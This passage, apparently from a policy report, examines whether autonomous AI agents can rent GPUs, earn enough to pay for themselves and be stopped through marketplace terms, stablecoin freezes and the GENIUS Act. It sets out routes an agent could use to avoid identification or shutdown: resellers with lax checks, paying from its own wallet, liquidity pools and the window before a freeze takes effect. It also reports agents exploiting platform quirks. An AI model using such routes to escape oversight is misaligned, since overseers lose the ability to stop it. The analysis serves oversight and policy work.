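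This is riskier for the machine's owner than rendering. The operator terms of Dispersed (2026), which took effect on 6 May, warn of ransomware, stolen data and permanently damaged hardware, and strongly recommend using a separate computer on an isolated network. The contracts on both sides contain identity rules, which is not surprising given how much access strangers get.

### What a Dispersed user agrees to

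Under the user terms of Dispersed (2026), in force since 21 May, a user must be at least 18 and have the legal capacity to make the agreement. A program lacks that capacity, so a person or company would have to accept the terms and let the agent use the account.

The terms forbid users from giving any third party access to the network without written consent. It is unclear whether an agent counts as a third party. A court would more likely treat the agent as the account holder's tool, which would leave the account holder responsible for what the agent does.

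Unless Render agrees otherwise, users pay by credit card, debit card, gift card or code, or a "similar method". They must keep a valid payment method on file, which Render can charge automatically. Stablecoins aren't on the list, so an agent with only a USDC wallet would need a special arrangement or a card from somebody else. Render pays operators in its own token, RENDER, on Solana, but an ordinary user may never need to use the blockchain.

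Each Render user must provide a full legal name, email address, nationality and residential address for KYC. The Render Network Foundation may also request a government identity document, proof of address or company registration papers. If the user doesn't supply them, the foundation can suspend or end their access immediately.

Users also promise to obey sanctions and export laws, including limits on supplying AI computing power to sanctioned places. This clause doesn't commit the foundation to screening names against a sanctions list.

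Users may run only permitted computing jobs on an operator's machine. If the operator or the network suspects that a user, or someone using the user's connection, intends to do anything else there, either can cut off access immediately "in their sole and absolute discretion". The user gives up any claim for the resulting losses. The network can also terminate a single job, in which case it must notify the user by email but owes a refund only if it had no cause.

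Dispersed offers no equivalent of Akash's optional notice period, so an agent whose only copy ran there could lose that copy because of a suspicion.

The foundation is a Cayman Islands entity with a board of directors. Most disputes with users go to arbitration in Grand Cayman, and the terms cap the foundation's liability at $1,000, with exceptions such as fraud and gross negligence. Someone harmed by a misused machine wouldn't normally be bound by these terms if they never agreed to them, but they might still have to pursue a foundation in another country.

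### What an operator agrees to

Operators must give the same details as users, plus a date of birth, and can join only after the foundation approves them from a waitlist. Dispersed's operator terms also ban virtual machines and computing from third-party providers unless the foundation authorizes them. Without this rule, an operator could rent a server from a cloud company and offer it on Dispersed, and the foundation might not know whose hardware a job was running on.

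The operator terms are inconsistent about checks on users. Near the beginning, the foundation makes no representation that it has vetted users or run background checks on them, and it warns that some may be "bad actors". Later, it promises to use "reasonable efforts" to run KYC and background checks on all users before granting them access.

Lawyers could reconcile the two clauses by reading them as a promise to try, without guaranteeing the result. But an operator still can't tell from the contract whether anyone checked a particular renter. The user terms contain the same two clauses about operators.

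The rules on monitoring are just as awkward, because operators are responsible for monitoring "all access, usage patterns, and activities" of renters on their machines but may not try to access a renter's job data, or copy or keep any data, network traffic or processes from a job. An operator could probably notice that a container was sending thousands of emails an hour, but reading one to check for fraud, or saving it as evidence, might break the contract.

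Suppose a renter uses an operator's machine to attack a hospital, and the hospital successfully sues the foundation. The operator has agreed to cover the foundation's losses from a renter's hacking, and the renter has agreed to cover the losses of both the foundation and the operator. If the renter is a real company with money, it ends up paying, but if the renter gave a false name and can't be found, the operator may have to pay.

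The foundation decides how carefully to check renters, but the contracts make operators bear much of the losses from a missed check. The foundation therefore has less financial reason to check thoroughly, although operators would presumably leave if it became known for admitting criminals.

### How much self-declared details prove

A US bank must verify the details it collects, but Dispersed's contracts let the foundation decide which documents, if any, to request. If it requests none, it has only what someone typed into a form, and a language model can easily invent a plausible name and address. Dispersed's user terms exclude the foundation's liability for losses from inaccurate or fraudulent information.

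A payment card is better evidence, but it may be stolen, and a gift code may not identify anyone.

Even identity documents are less reliable than they used to be. The hosting company ishosting says in *Why do I need to complete KYC* that it used to moderate customers itself, and that it added an identity check after AI brought what it describes as hundreds of suspicious people with stolen or generated documents and cards. This is one company's account of its own decision, but if sellers have to worry about forged documents, a typed name is weak evidence of who a renter is.

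Collecting the details is still useful. Most honest customers will give their real names, so the foundation will know whom to contact if their agents misbehave. When something looks suspicious, the foundation can ask for a document and suspend a user who can't produce one, without having to prove misuse. This helps to stop a program, but it doesn't help to compensate anyone the program has harmed.

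Even a perfect identity check would not stop a real adult from opening an account with accurate details, handing it to an agent and then losing interest. On io.net, the agent could keep topping up in USDC until the key expired, with nobody logging in. On Dispersed, the network would keep charging the card. Each company would have someone to contact, but that person might not have looked at the agent for months and might not know how to stop it.

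### Renters who come through a reseller

Some renters never deal with the marketplace directly. Dispersed's operator terms count renters who come through "service providers who utilize the Network's APIs" as clients. For instance, a company could build a website for renting GPUs and place its customers' orders on Dispersed through its own account. It would need the foundation's consent because of the ban on third-party access.

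The KYC clause applies to all clients, which on a literal reading includes the reseller's customers. But the contracts don't specify who collects those customers' details, who checks them or how long anyone keeps them. A careful reseller might ask for passports, while another might accept an email address and a payment in USDC. A self-funding agent could then use Dispersed through the second reseller even though it could never have accepted the user terms itself, and the foundation's records might show only the reseller's name.

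Something similar can happen on io.net, depending on how the reseller uses its keys. *Agent Cloud* lets an application that serves many customers pass along a key with each call. io.net can tell the customers apart and block one of them if each has an io.net account and the application forwards that customer's key, but it sees a single account if the application uses its own key for everybody.

If a reseller has 500 customers and one is an agent that sends spam, the marketplace can trace the spam to a machine and end that rental without knowing whose it is. To stop the agent from renting another machine, the marketplace needs the reseller to identify the customer and close its account. If the reseller can't or won't, the marketplace can suspend the reseller, but this also cuts off 499 customers who have done nothing wrong. A marketplace would probably hesitate to do that over spam, but not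 over a serious attack.

A reseller also gives victims and authorities another party to pursue. As a user of Dispersed, it has agreed to cover losses arising from the jobs it runs there, unless it has negotiated different terms. A claim against an established business may be worth more than one against the agent's unknown owner. That is less likely if the reseller is a new company with no assets, or if it gave the foundation false details.

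## Can an agent earn enough to rent its own machines, and has any done so?

In late 2026, renting a GPU that can run a medium-sized open-weight model costs about $1,100 a month. An agent that buys inference from a model company instead can operate on several hundred dollars a month or less. Some agents have earned money, but there is little evidence that any has covered costs like these for long.

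### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when the revenue it can expect over a period at least matches what it costs to run over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over a day, a week or some other period. E[R] is the expected value of that revenue, meaning the average over good and bad outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The costs are:

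- **C_inf**, inference: calls to a model, or the GPU time to run one.
- **C_tool**, tools: outside software services, including other companies' models.
- **C_cloud**, cloud: servers, containers and storage.
- **C_tx**, transactions: the fees for sending crypto payments.
- **C_retry**, retries: what the agent wastes on failed attempts and on repeating them.

These categories overlap, since a rented GPU could count as either inference or cloud. This doesn't matter as long as each bill appears only once.

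Transaction fees are usually tiny. Daodu reports that Akash expects fees across its entire marketplace to total 0.075 SOL a day once it runs on Solana, or about $7 at the 3 November 2026 price. Retrying failed work can cost much more. If one attempt in five fails and the agent retries until it succeeds, it needs 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 attempts per success on average, which adds 25% to the cost of the work. If four in five fail, it needs five attempts on average.

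Because the condition is about averages, an agent can meet it and still run out of money. An agent that costs $25 a day and is paid $900 once, at the end of each 30-day month, makes a monthly profit of $150 but needs $750 in savings to reach its first payday. On Akash, where a lease closes once the escrow is empty, a $5 deposit would run out on the first day.

### Two monthly budgets

The first budget is for an agent that runs its loop on a small server and sends its prompts to a hosted model. The server costs perhaps $5 a month, based on the "$5 server" Conway Research mentions in Automaton's documentation. Qu and colleagues cite an inference cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5 in some configurations, as of April 2026.

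In the second budget, the agent rents an A100, a data-center GPU that Nvidia launched in 2020, and runs an open-weight model on it around the clock. On 3 November 2026, Akash Network gave an average price of $1.49 an hour for the 80 GB version, or about $1,090 for a month of 730 hours.

| Monthly cost | Small server and hosted model | Open-weight model on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $730 (730 hours at $1) | $1,088 (730 hours at $1.49) |
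| Cloud | $5 | None, as the loop runs on the same machine |
| Transactions | Negligible | $3 to convert AKT into ACT, at the proposed 0.25% |
| **Total** | **About $735** | **About $1,090** |

The agent therefore has to earn about $24 a day in the first case and $36 in the second. Both totals leave out the cost of tools, which the agent would need either way. They also assume that the agent works day and night, so a failed attempt wastes an hour it has already paid for but doesn't raise the total.

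The first total is rough because inference prices vary so much. At samiopenlife's $30 a day, inference alone would cost about $913 a month. But Faisal (2026) wrote in December, in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, that the price of using AI models keeps falling, so an agent could probably do the same work for less than in the spring.

The agent can also cut its inference bill by running for fewer hours. Christopher points out that an always-on agent pays for inference every time it wakes up to look for work, even if it finds none. If it runs for only two hours a day, its inference costs fall to about $61 a month. A rented GPU costs the same whether or not the agent has customers, so a slow month is much more dangerous for an agent that rents one.

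Akash Network suggests saving money by running a GPU for 16 hours a day instead of 24, because billing stops when the deployment does. But an agent that runs on that GPU couldn't restart itself after shutting down. It would need a small server elsewhere to keep its files and place the next order.

### How large a model the money buys

An agent could spend much less than $1,090 if a small model were good enough for its work. Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing*, an undated live list, shows average prices for gaming GPUs of well under a dollar an hour. The table combines those averages with dated prices for the A100 and the H200, a newer data-center GPU that Akash Network priced on 22 October 2026.

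| GPU | Memory | Akash price per hour | Cost of 730 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | $0.36 | $263 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $0.58 | $423 |
| A100 | 80 GB | $1.49 | $1,088 |
| H100 | 80 GB | $2.73 | $1,993 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $3.85 | $2,811 |

The whole model has to fit in GPU memory. In a common format, each parameter (one of the numbers that make up a trained model) takes two bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB and fits on an RTX 4090, while one with 30 billion needs 60 GB and fits on an A100. A model with 70 billion needs 140 GB, which requires one H200 or two H100s. Compressed versions need less memory but may give worse answers.

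The largest open-weight models are far more expensive to run. Running DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H100s would cost about $31,900 a month at Akash's average price. An agent that needs a model of that size would almost certainly pay less for hosted inference, because the provider spreads the hardware cost over many customers.

### Which of these agents needs a GPU marketplace

The agent on the first budget doesn't need a GPU. It depends on the host of its small server and on a company that sells inference, and either can cut it off. It can pay for inference in crypto through OpenRouter or AI/ML API, according to Qu and colleagues. OpenRouter offers many companies' models, so an agent that lost access to one could switch to another, but it would still need OpenRouter.

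The agent on the second budget needs a GPU, but it needs a decentralized marketplace only if ordinary GPU clouds won't serve it. Price is a weak reason to choose a marketplace. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives the list prices of Massed Compute, a conventional GPU cloud, on 8 October 2026 as $1.35 an hour for an A100 and $2.73 for an H100. The A100 price is slightly lower than Akash's, and the H100 price is the same. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 on 16 October.

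Akash has reported savings of 70 to 85%, but these look less impressive because the comparison is with AWS, an expensive seller. The price comparison for the H200 is more favorable to Akash. In Akash's own comparison, other providers charged between $4.50 and $10.60 an hour, although it checked their prices two months before its own. Allen and colleagues conclude that decentralized AI in general still needs more rigorous and direct cost comparisons with centralized services.

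A machine also may not be available at its listed price. Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe trying to rent one H200 on Akash in *Akash Network*, an undated entry in their ClusterMAX 2.0 ratings of GPU clouds. They couldn't get an H200 or an H100, and when they requested several lesser GPUs, including the RTX 4090, they saw only a screen that said it was waiting for bids. They waited a few hours. Supply may well have improved since, but an agent whose lease is about to end can't wait that long.

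On these figures, renting its own A100 costs an agent about $355 a month more than hosted inference, and the agent probably gets a weaker model. In return, it doesn't depend on model companies. It might recover some of the difference by selling spare capacity, because a GPU can process requests from several customers at once.

### Scarcity, resale and token prices

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which raises the cost of a month (730 hours) from $1,241 to about $1,716. On-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had some wouldn't give it up. A shortage like this is worse for an agent than for a company, because a company can sign a contract for a year, while an agent that rents by the hour may find nothing to rent.

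Prices for older chips have been steadier since then. Akash Network put the average A100 at $1.54 an hour on 16 August 2026, five cents above the November figure. Prices varied more between providers, from $1.07 to $1.83 an hour, or $781 to $1,336 a month. An agent can therefore save up to $555 a month per A100 by comparing bids.

By early December there were signs of a surplus. Faisal recounts that brokers told The Information that AI startups had rented more computing power than they could use and were quietly reselling it, and that some long-term leases had become 30 to 40% cheaper within weeks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. If hourly A100 prices fell as much, the agent's GPU would cost between about $650 and $760 a month, close to the first budget.

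Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026) reported on 5 December that hourly GPU prices were fairly steady, and that the price of Nvidia's newer B200 had risen over three months from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour on one index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on another. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs, said in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, which could reconcile these reports. A single agent would be at the cheap end of that market, but Musk is a seller and has an interest in how people see it.

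Overclock Labs' announcement *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (17 November 2026) describes planned contracts that will let developers and businesses secure GPU capacity for a later date at a price fixed in advance. An agent with savings could protect itself against a shortage with such a contract, if Akash sells them to buyers who have only a crypto wallet.

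An agent also risks losing money if it holds a token whose price falls. AKT fell 12.1% in the week to 3 November, according to Daodu. An agent that had set aside a month's A100 rent in AKT at the start of that week would have lost about $132, enough for 88 hours of GPU time. It could have avoided the loss by holding USDC, or by converting the AKT into ACT straight away.

Holding a marketplace's token is riskier over the longer term. Daodu notes that the tokens of Render and Helium, two earlier networks that moved to Solana, have since lost 89% and 81% of their value, while Solana's own token gained 120%. The move may not have caused these losses, but they are a good reason for an agent not to keep its savings in such a token.

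### Automaton and Conway Cloud

A person provides Automaton's first money. The documentation gives a command the creator can use to add funds, with $5 as the example amount. During setup, the program asks for the creator's wallet address. If an Automaton copies itself, it pays the first money into the copy's wallet.

Conway Research leaves each Automaton to find its own income. The program's built-in rules allow only honest work that people choose to pay for, forbid spam and scams, and require it to accept being shut down rather than harm anyone. When its balance is critically low, however, the program enters a mode described as "seeking any path to revenue". The rules are meant to take priority, but it is unclear whether a language model would follow them with only a few cents left, and the documentation reports no test of this.

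Automatons run on the servers that Sigil bought for Conway Cloud, and Conway Research claims that a wallet is enough to use them. Conway Cloud also sells access to commercial models, which in early 2026 included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish these models' weights, so Conway Cloud presumably buys access from them or from a reseller, under an account in somebody's name. These suppliers can probably identify Conway Cloud, even if an agent can use it anonymously.

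Several parties could stop an Automaton. Whoever runs Conway Cloud can turn off the server, and a model company can cut off Conway Cloud. A user who runs the program on a personal computer can end the process. The creator has the right to inspect every change the program makes to its own code, although the listed commands cover only status, logs and funding.

Conway Research's documentation reports no earnings. Conway Cloud's expansion suggests some demand for its servers, but the people paying for them may have been hobbyists funding their own agents.

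### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is an experiment in which agents have to support themselves financially and can produce successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) briefly describes it as the real-world basis for a piece of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners. The agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, and they launch crypto tokens to pay their running costs. The description doesn't identify who paid for the first agents, though presumably the people who started the experiment did.

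Hu and Fangting summarize an earlier study of the system in which agents survived and died out under real market pressure. Some exploited quirks in the platforms they used, and descendants came to behave differently from one another. So at least a few agents got enough money to keep running for a time.

People who buy an agent's token are usually betting that someone else will pay more for it later, rather than paying for the agent's work. The proceeds count as revenue in Qu and colleagues' condition, but they resemble money a startup raises from investors, which runs out unless the business finds customers. If an agent also keeps part of its wealth in its own token, it loses savings and sales income at the same time when people lose interest.

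The agents run on a blockchain secured by TEEs. Inside a TEE, an agent can generate a wallet key that nobody else can read, not even the person who launched the agent. Hu and Fangting conclude that nobody can shut down such an agent, and that if it goes bankrupt, someone can revive it by topping up its wallet, perhaps decades later. That is plausible for a program that runs entirely on a blockchain. An agent with a language model also needs a server, which the server's owner can turn off. Topping up the wallet will revive the agent only if its program and memory still exist and something is running that can detect the payment.

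### AgentKit and its cartoonist

EigenCloud, which sells computing inside TEEs, released a test version of AgentKit on 26 March 2026. The toolkit helps developers build agents that hold USDC, run social media accounts and pay for their own computing. *EigenCloud Launches AgentKit Beta for Autonomous AI Agents With Crypto Wallets* (Hisokawa, 2026) reports that EigenCloud demonstrated the toolkit with Sovra, a "sovereign AI cartoonist" that makes content, auctions it and pays its computing bill from its own treasury.

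EigenCloud built Sovra, so it presumably supplied its initial funding. Sovra earns its income by auctioning cartoons, which is closer to ordinary work than launching a token. However, people may bid more for a cartoon because it came from a famous experiment. Hisokawa's report gives no sales figures, so there is no way to tell whether Sovra covers its costs.

Sovra runs on EigenCloud's machines. AgentKit sends inference requests to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so agents built with it are on the first budget and don't need a GPU marketplace. These agents can pay in USDC or by credit card, and their encrypted memory survives if a machine fails or restarts.

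Developers set limits on an agent's spending. EigenCloud sells the computing Sovra uses and runs its connection to the model companies, so it could presumably stop Sovra by withdrawing either. Hisokawa writes that the rules on Sovra don't depend on any single operator, which may be true of the rules themselves.

### Who gets the profit

People usually launch an agent like this for the money it makes. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the income when an agent has copies. The copies can keep everything in independent wallets, share one wallet with the developer, or each keep a private wallet and pass on part of any surplus above a set amount, like a tax.

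Qu and colleagues expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear first, because they pay the developer. Both arrangements make an agent less anonymous than it looks. With a shared wallet, the developer can cut off the copies' funds by withdrawing the money. With a tax, the agent's regular payments lead to a person who will eventually want to spend them. An agent that keeps all its earnings is the hardest to trace, but hardly anyone has a financial reason to build one.

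The Levangie Labs agents on Akash are an example of the usual arrangement, in which a company with paying clients rents the machines and collects the profit.

### Tests of the separate skills

RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, tests many of the skills that an independent agent would need. The tasks fall into 20 families and cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files out of a protected system, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. The institute tried five leading models on the tasks.

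The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine families. A real agent might not get ten tries, because it could lose its money or its account on the first failure. The models could rent servers from cloud companies and write programs that spread copies of themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat.

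Progress was fast. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said two models had scored above 60% on its self-replication tests, though it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Models in late 2026 are much more capable, so RepliBench's scores from spring 2025 are now mainly of historical interest.

Identity checks have changed differently as an obstacle, because whether they stop an agent depends on the seller as well as on the model. An agent that pays Akash from its own wallet faces no KYC check, so it doesn't need to be able to pass one.

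An agent's finances depend strongly on its success rate. The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark, gave agents complete freelance projects such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5%, but this was an early score and shouldn't be taken as a measure of what agents can do at the end of 2026. To cover its costs, an agent paid only for acceptable work must charge at least its cost per attempt divided by its chance of success. If each attempt costs $10, the minimum price per project is $400 at a success rate of 2.5%, $40 at 25% and about $13 at 75%.

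In practice, an agent that failed 39 customers out of 40 would soon have no customers, whatever it charged. Qu and colleagues also point out that benchmarks rarely measure revenue and cost together, so an agent can pass a test even if it spent more on inference than the task was worth.

Long jobs are also cited as a weak point, because an agent builds on its own earlier output and small mistakes accumulate. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. Modest gains in reliability can therefore make an unprofitable agent profitable.

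### What agents have earned

In one of the better results in Qu and colleagues' paper, an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or no more than ten cents a post, according to a 2025 report by Benavides. If the agent kept this up, it would earn about $870 a month, enough to cover the $735 budget or rent an RTX 5090, but not an A100.

The agent probably couldn't sustain this income. The figure covers a single week, and Qu and colleagues don't report the agent's costs. A platform that pays for blog posts has good reason to stop paying for thousands of automated ones.

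By contrast, samiopenlife, the self-described agent, reported earning $50 in 79 days after spending $2,370. Revenue covered about 2% of the costs, so somebody else must have paid the rest. This account could be unusual or even invented, but an agent (or a person posing as one) has little reason to exaggerate its own failure.

These two cases are too few to show what a typical agent earns, and the most profitable agents may belong to people who don't publish their results. Those agents are most likely to be trading. Qu and colleagues cite several projects in which language models trade stocks and crypto, and a trading agent doesn't need customers. But it competes with professional firms and can lose the money it needs for rent within hours.

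An agent's income can also depend on an identified person even when its spending doesn't. The blogging agent earned its $200 through a platform, and such platforms normally pay an account holder. Without an account holder, an agent would have to find customers willing to pay its wallet directly.

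## Can the payments be stopped?

The companies that issue stablecoins can freeze an agent's stablecoins in any wallet without the wallet's key. But somebody first has to connect the wallet with the agent, and a freeze doesn't affect computing time the agent has already bought. The marketplaces' own tokens are harder to freeze, so anyone who wants to stop a payment in them mostly has to go through the companies that exchange them for dollars.

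### From the customer to the provider's bank

Suppose a customer pays an agent $250 in USDC, and the agent spends it all renting an A100 on Akash. At the November price of $1.49 an hour, this buys about a week. The agent first has to swap the USDC for AKT and convert the AKT into ACT. The provider earns AKT during the week, sells it on an exchange and withdraws dollars to a bank.

| Stage | Who could refuse or freeze it | Ground | Speed |
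|---|---|---|---|
| The customer sends USDC from an exchange account | The exchange | Sanctions and money-laundering law, or its own terms | Before the money leaves |
| The agent holds the USDC | Circle | Sanctions, a seizure warrant or another court order | Minutes once Circle acts, but the legal work may take far longer |
| The agent swaps USDC for AKT | The exchange, if a company runs it | Same as for the customer's exchange | Before the swap |
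| The deposit is in Akash's escrow | Large validators or token holders, acting together | No routine legal procedure | However long it takes them to agree |
| The provider sells AKT and withdraws dollars | The exchange and the bank | Identity checks, sanctions and money-laundering law | At once, but after the machine has done the work |

The companies at the two ends of the payment chain know the most about the people involved. The customer's exchange knows the customer and the provider's bank knows the provider, but neither necessarily knows anything about the agent. The bank also gets involved too late to stop the agent's week-long rental. It could close the provider's account, which might make the provider more careful about future renters.

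Circle is the only company in the table that can act directly on the agent's USDC savings. It loses that power when the agent swaps the USDC for something else, so it cannot act on a deposit of ACT.

Renting from io.net takes fewer steps, because the agent can pay the x402 bill in USDC. The payment provider, which *Agent Cloud* doesn't name, could presumably reject the payment, and io.net could refuse to credit it.

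### How an issuer freezes an address

A stablecoin exists as entries in a smart contract that records how many coins each address holds. As Daodu (2026) explained in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, the contracts for USDC and for USDT, Tether's dollar coin, include a blacklist that the issuer controls. The contract checks this list before each transfer and rejects the transfer if the address is on it. The issuer can therefore freeze an agent's money just by adding the agent's address to the list.

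Tether's blacklist stops an address from sending USDT, while Circle's stops it from sending or receiving USDC. Customers could therefore keep paying USDT to a frozen agent, which couldn't spend it. Neither blacklist affects other tokens at the same address. On Solana, where io.net collects its USDC, Circle can instead freeze the account that holds the coins, with much the same effect.

The freeze transaction itself is quick and cheap. Whale Alert (2026), which tracks large crypto transactions, recorded a freeze of about 175 million USDT at one Ethereum address on 29 October, for a network fee of about $75. An issuer can also freeze several addresses at once, so that the owner can't see the first freeze and empty the rest. Tether froze five addresses holding about 24.35 million USDT in a single Ethereum block on 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding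 24.35 Million USDT* (2026).

Issuers of coins such as USDC can also take an agent's money. US courts regularly order them to "burn" coins, which permanently removes them from circulation, and issue the same number to a wallet the government controls. Keeping the agent's wallet key inside a TEE doesn't prevent this, because the TEE protects only the key.

### How much issuers have frozen, and how quickly

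Tether had frozen a total of $4.4 billion by April 2026, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). The article reports that Tether froze the $344 million at two addresses after the US government shared information about them. In January, Tether froze $182 million at five addresses on the Tron blockchain after a law enforcement request, according to The Block's *Tether freezes $182 million in USDT tied to five Tron addresses* (2026).

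Circle freezes much less than Tether. The Block cites a December 2025 report by AMLBot, a compliance company, that put the value of USDT freezes at about 30 times that of USDC freezes. USDT is the bigger coin, but not 30 times bigger. Agents mostly use USDC, so Tether's totals probably overstate the risk to them.

The largest test of freezing funds came on 29 October 2026, after thieves believed to be linked to North Korea robbed the exchange Binance. Within hours, Tether froze about $1.57 billion in USDT and Circle froze more than $800 million in USDC. Binance put the total frozen on blockchains at about $3 billion. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the thieves had taken $6.4 billion in 20 minutes. By those figures, a little over half of the money escaped the freezes, despite attention from the whole industry.

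Announcements of freezes rarely give the time of the original request, so the full delay is hard to measure. Part of it is visible on the blockchain, where one person at Tether publicly submits a USDT freeze and others must confirm it before it takes effect. AMLBot reported in May 2025 that since 2017 owners had moved about $78 million out of the targeted addresses between those two steps, which in one case were 44 minutes apart. A program watching for these submissions would need only seconds to react. Tether could close this gap by collecting the approvals privately.

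Tether doesn't always wait for a court before freezing USDT. More than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries work with Tether, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal. These agencies often request a freeze before they start formal proceedings. Since December 2023, Tether's policy has been to freeze wallets on the US sanctions list. It also sometimes freezes wallets without any request, based on its own analysis of their transactions.

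### What the GENIUS Act requires

From 18 January 2027, the U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) will allow a US company to issue a payment stablecoin only if it has the technology to carry out any "lawful order", including an order to freeze coins, and will use it. Until then, US freezes rest on older law, such as sanctions and court orders, and on the issuers' own policies.

A lawful order must be final and valid, rest on federal law, and come from a court or an authorized federal agency. It must require the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or block the transfer of coins it created. It must also identify the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal. An order to freeze one agent's address could meet these conditions, but an order to freeze all AI agents' wallets almost certainly couldn't, because the issuer would have no way to know which wallets those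 were.

The act also requires issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law. FinCEN, the Treasury office that enforces money-laundering rules, and OFAC, the one that runs sanctions, proposed detailed rules in April 2026. Their *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) would apply both duties to the secondary market, where people who aren't the issuer's customers trade coins among themselves. An agent would be in this market, since it gets its USDC from its customers and may never deal with Circle.

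Under FinCEN's approach, issuers would act when another law or an order required it, and wouldn't have to judge for themselves whether a transaction is illegal. Sanctions rules are stricter, because an issuer can be liable for a violation it had no reason to know about. Issuers therefore have a strong incentive to check addresses against the sanctions list, but much less reason to look for an agent that sends fraudulent emails.

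The issuer also would not have to identify the agent. Sanneh (2026) reported in June, in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, that regulators wanted to limit identity checks to the issuers' direct customers. They provisionally rejected requiring checks on everyone who holds the coin, which they considered unfeasible. Circle could therefore comply fully with the proposed rules while knowing only an agent's address.

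These rules are at different stages. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, published its main rule on 21 October 2026. It covers matters such as reserves, redemption and custody, but according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), it leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking. In June, the OCC had proposed rules on how issuers should comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US money-laundering law, PYMNTS reported in *OCC Applying Bank Secrecy Act to Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The FinCEN and OFAC rules also appear to still be proposals, so their details could change.

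An agent can't avoid a freeze by keeping its own keys. The act exempts direct transfers between two individuals and transactions through a wallet that an individual controls, but only from its section on who may issue and sell stablecoins. The duty to obey freezing orders is in another section, so the exemption doesn't affect it.

### Exchanges

Tether is a foreign company, so the act reaches it mainly through exchanges and other businesses that deal in crypto. They may offer a foreign stablecoin in the United States only if its issuer is able and willing to comply with lawful orders. From 18 July 2028, they may generally sell people in the United States only coins from approved US issuers and some foreign ones. In August, the Treasury proposed rules that would extend liability under the act to exchanges, according to *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026).

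An exchange that holds customers' money can lock an account without changing anything on the blockchain. It can do this for any token, including AKT and bitcoin, and it normally knows who the customer is. Exchanges are therefore a good place to stop a provider or developer from cashing out, but they are less useful against an agent that never opens an account.

Such an agent can trade through a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds two tokens and swaps one for the other at a price calculated from their balances. The GENIUS Act's definition of a crypto service provider excludes people who take part in these pools, validators, and developers of software for private wallets. The agent could therefore swap USDC for another token without dealing with a company that the act requires to run checks. If Circle has already frozen the agent's address, however, the agent can't send its USDC to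 the pool.

In November 2026, FinCEN also withdrew a 2020 proposal to make financial companies collect identifying information on many more cross-border payments, including crypto, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The proposal would have lowered the threshold from $3,000 to $250, which is roughly what the agent spends on GPUs each week.

### Companies that process x402 payments

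x402 only delivers the bill, and the payment itself goes through a blockchain. Many sellers use a company called a facilitator to check the agent's signed payment and submit it. Coinbase, the US exchange that backs x402, runs one. A facilitator can screen the agent's address and refuse to process the payment, which takes effect before the seller delivers anything.

This power is weaker than Circle's because a refusal stops only one purchase. The agent keeps its money and can try a seller that uses another facilitator or checks payments itself. Coinbase's x402 business is also still small. In *The agent economy: how ERC-8004 and x402 turn AI into a market participant* (2026), the crypto news outlet ForkLog put its volume at about $25 million a month.

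The alternatives from larger payment companies give their operators more control. Google's AP2 works only with verified merchants, so an agent could buy through it but would need an identified business behind it to sell. Stripe's MPP lets an agent set aside a sum, such as $100, and spend it in many tiny payments that the system later combines into one. Visa and Mastercard are among the companies testing MPP, but it handled only $5,000 in its first week.

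### Analysis firms and the problem of finding the address

An issuer can freeze an address only if someone identifies it. Blockchain analysis firms such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs do much of this work. They follow public transactions, group addresses that seem to have the same owner, and label those that belong to known exchanges, thieves or sanctioned people. They sell these labels to exchanges, issuers and police forces.

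An agent that sells things must give its customers a payment address, which makes it fairly easy to find in one respect. A customer it defrauds already has the address that a warrant would need to name.

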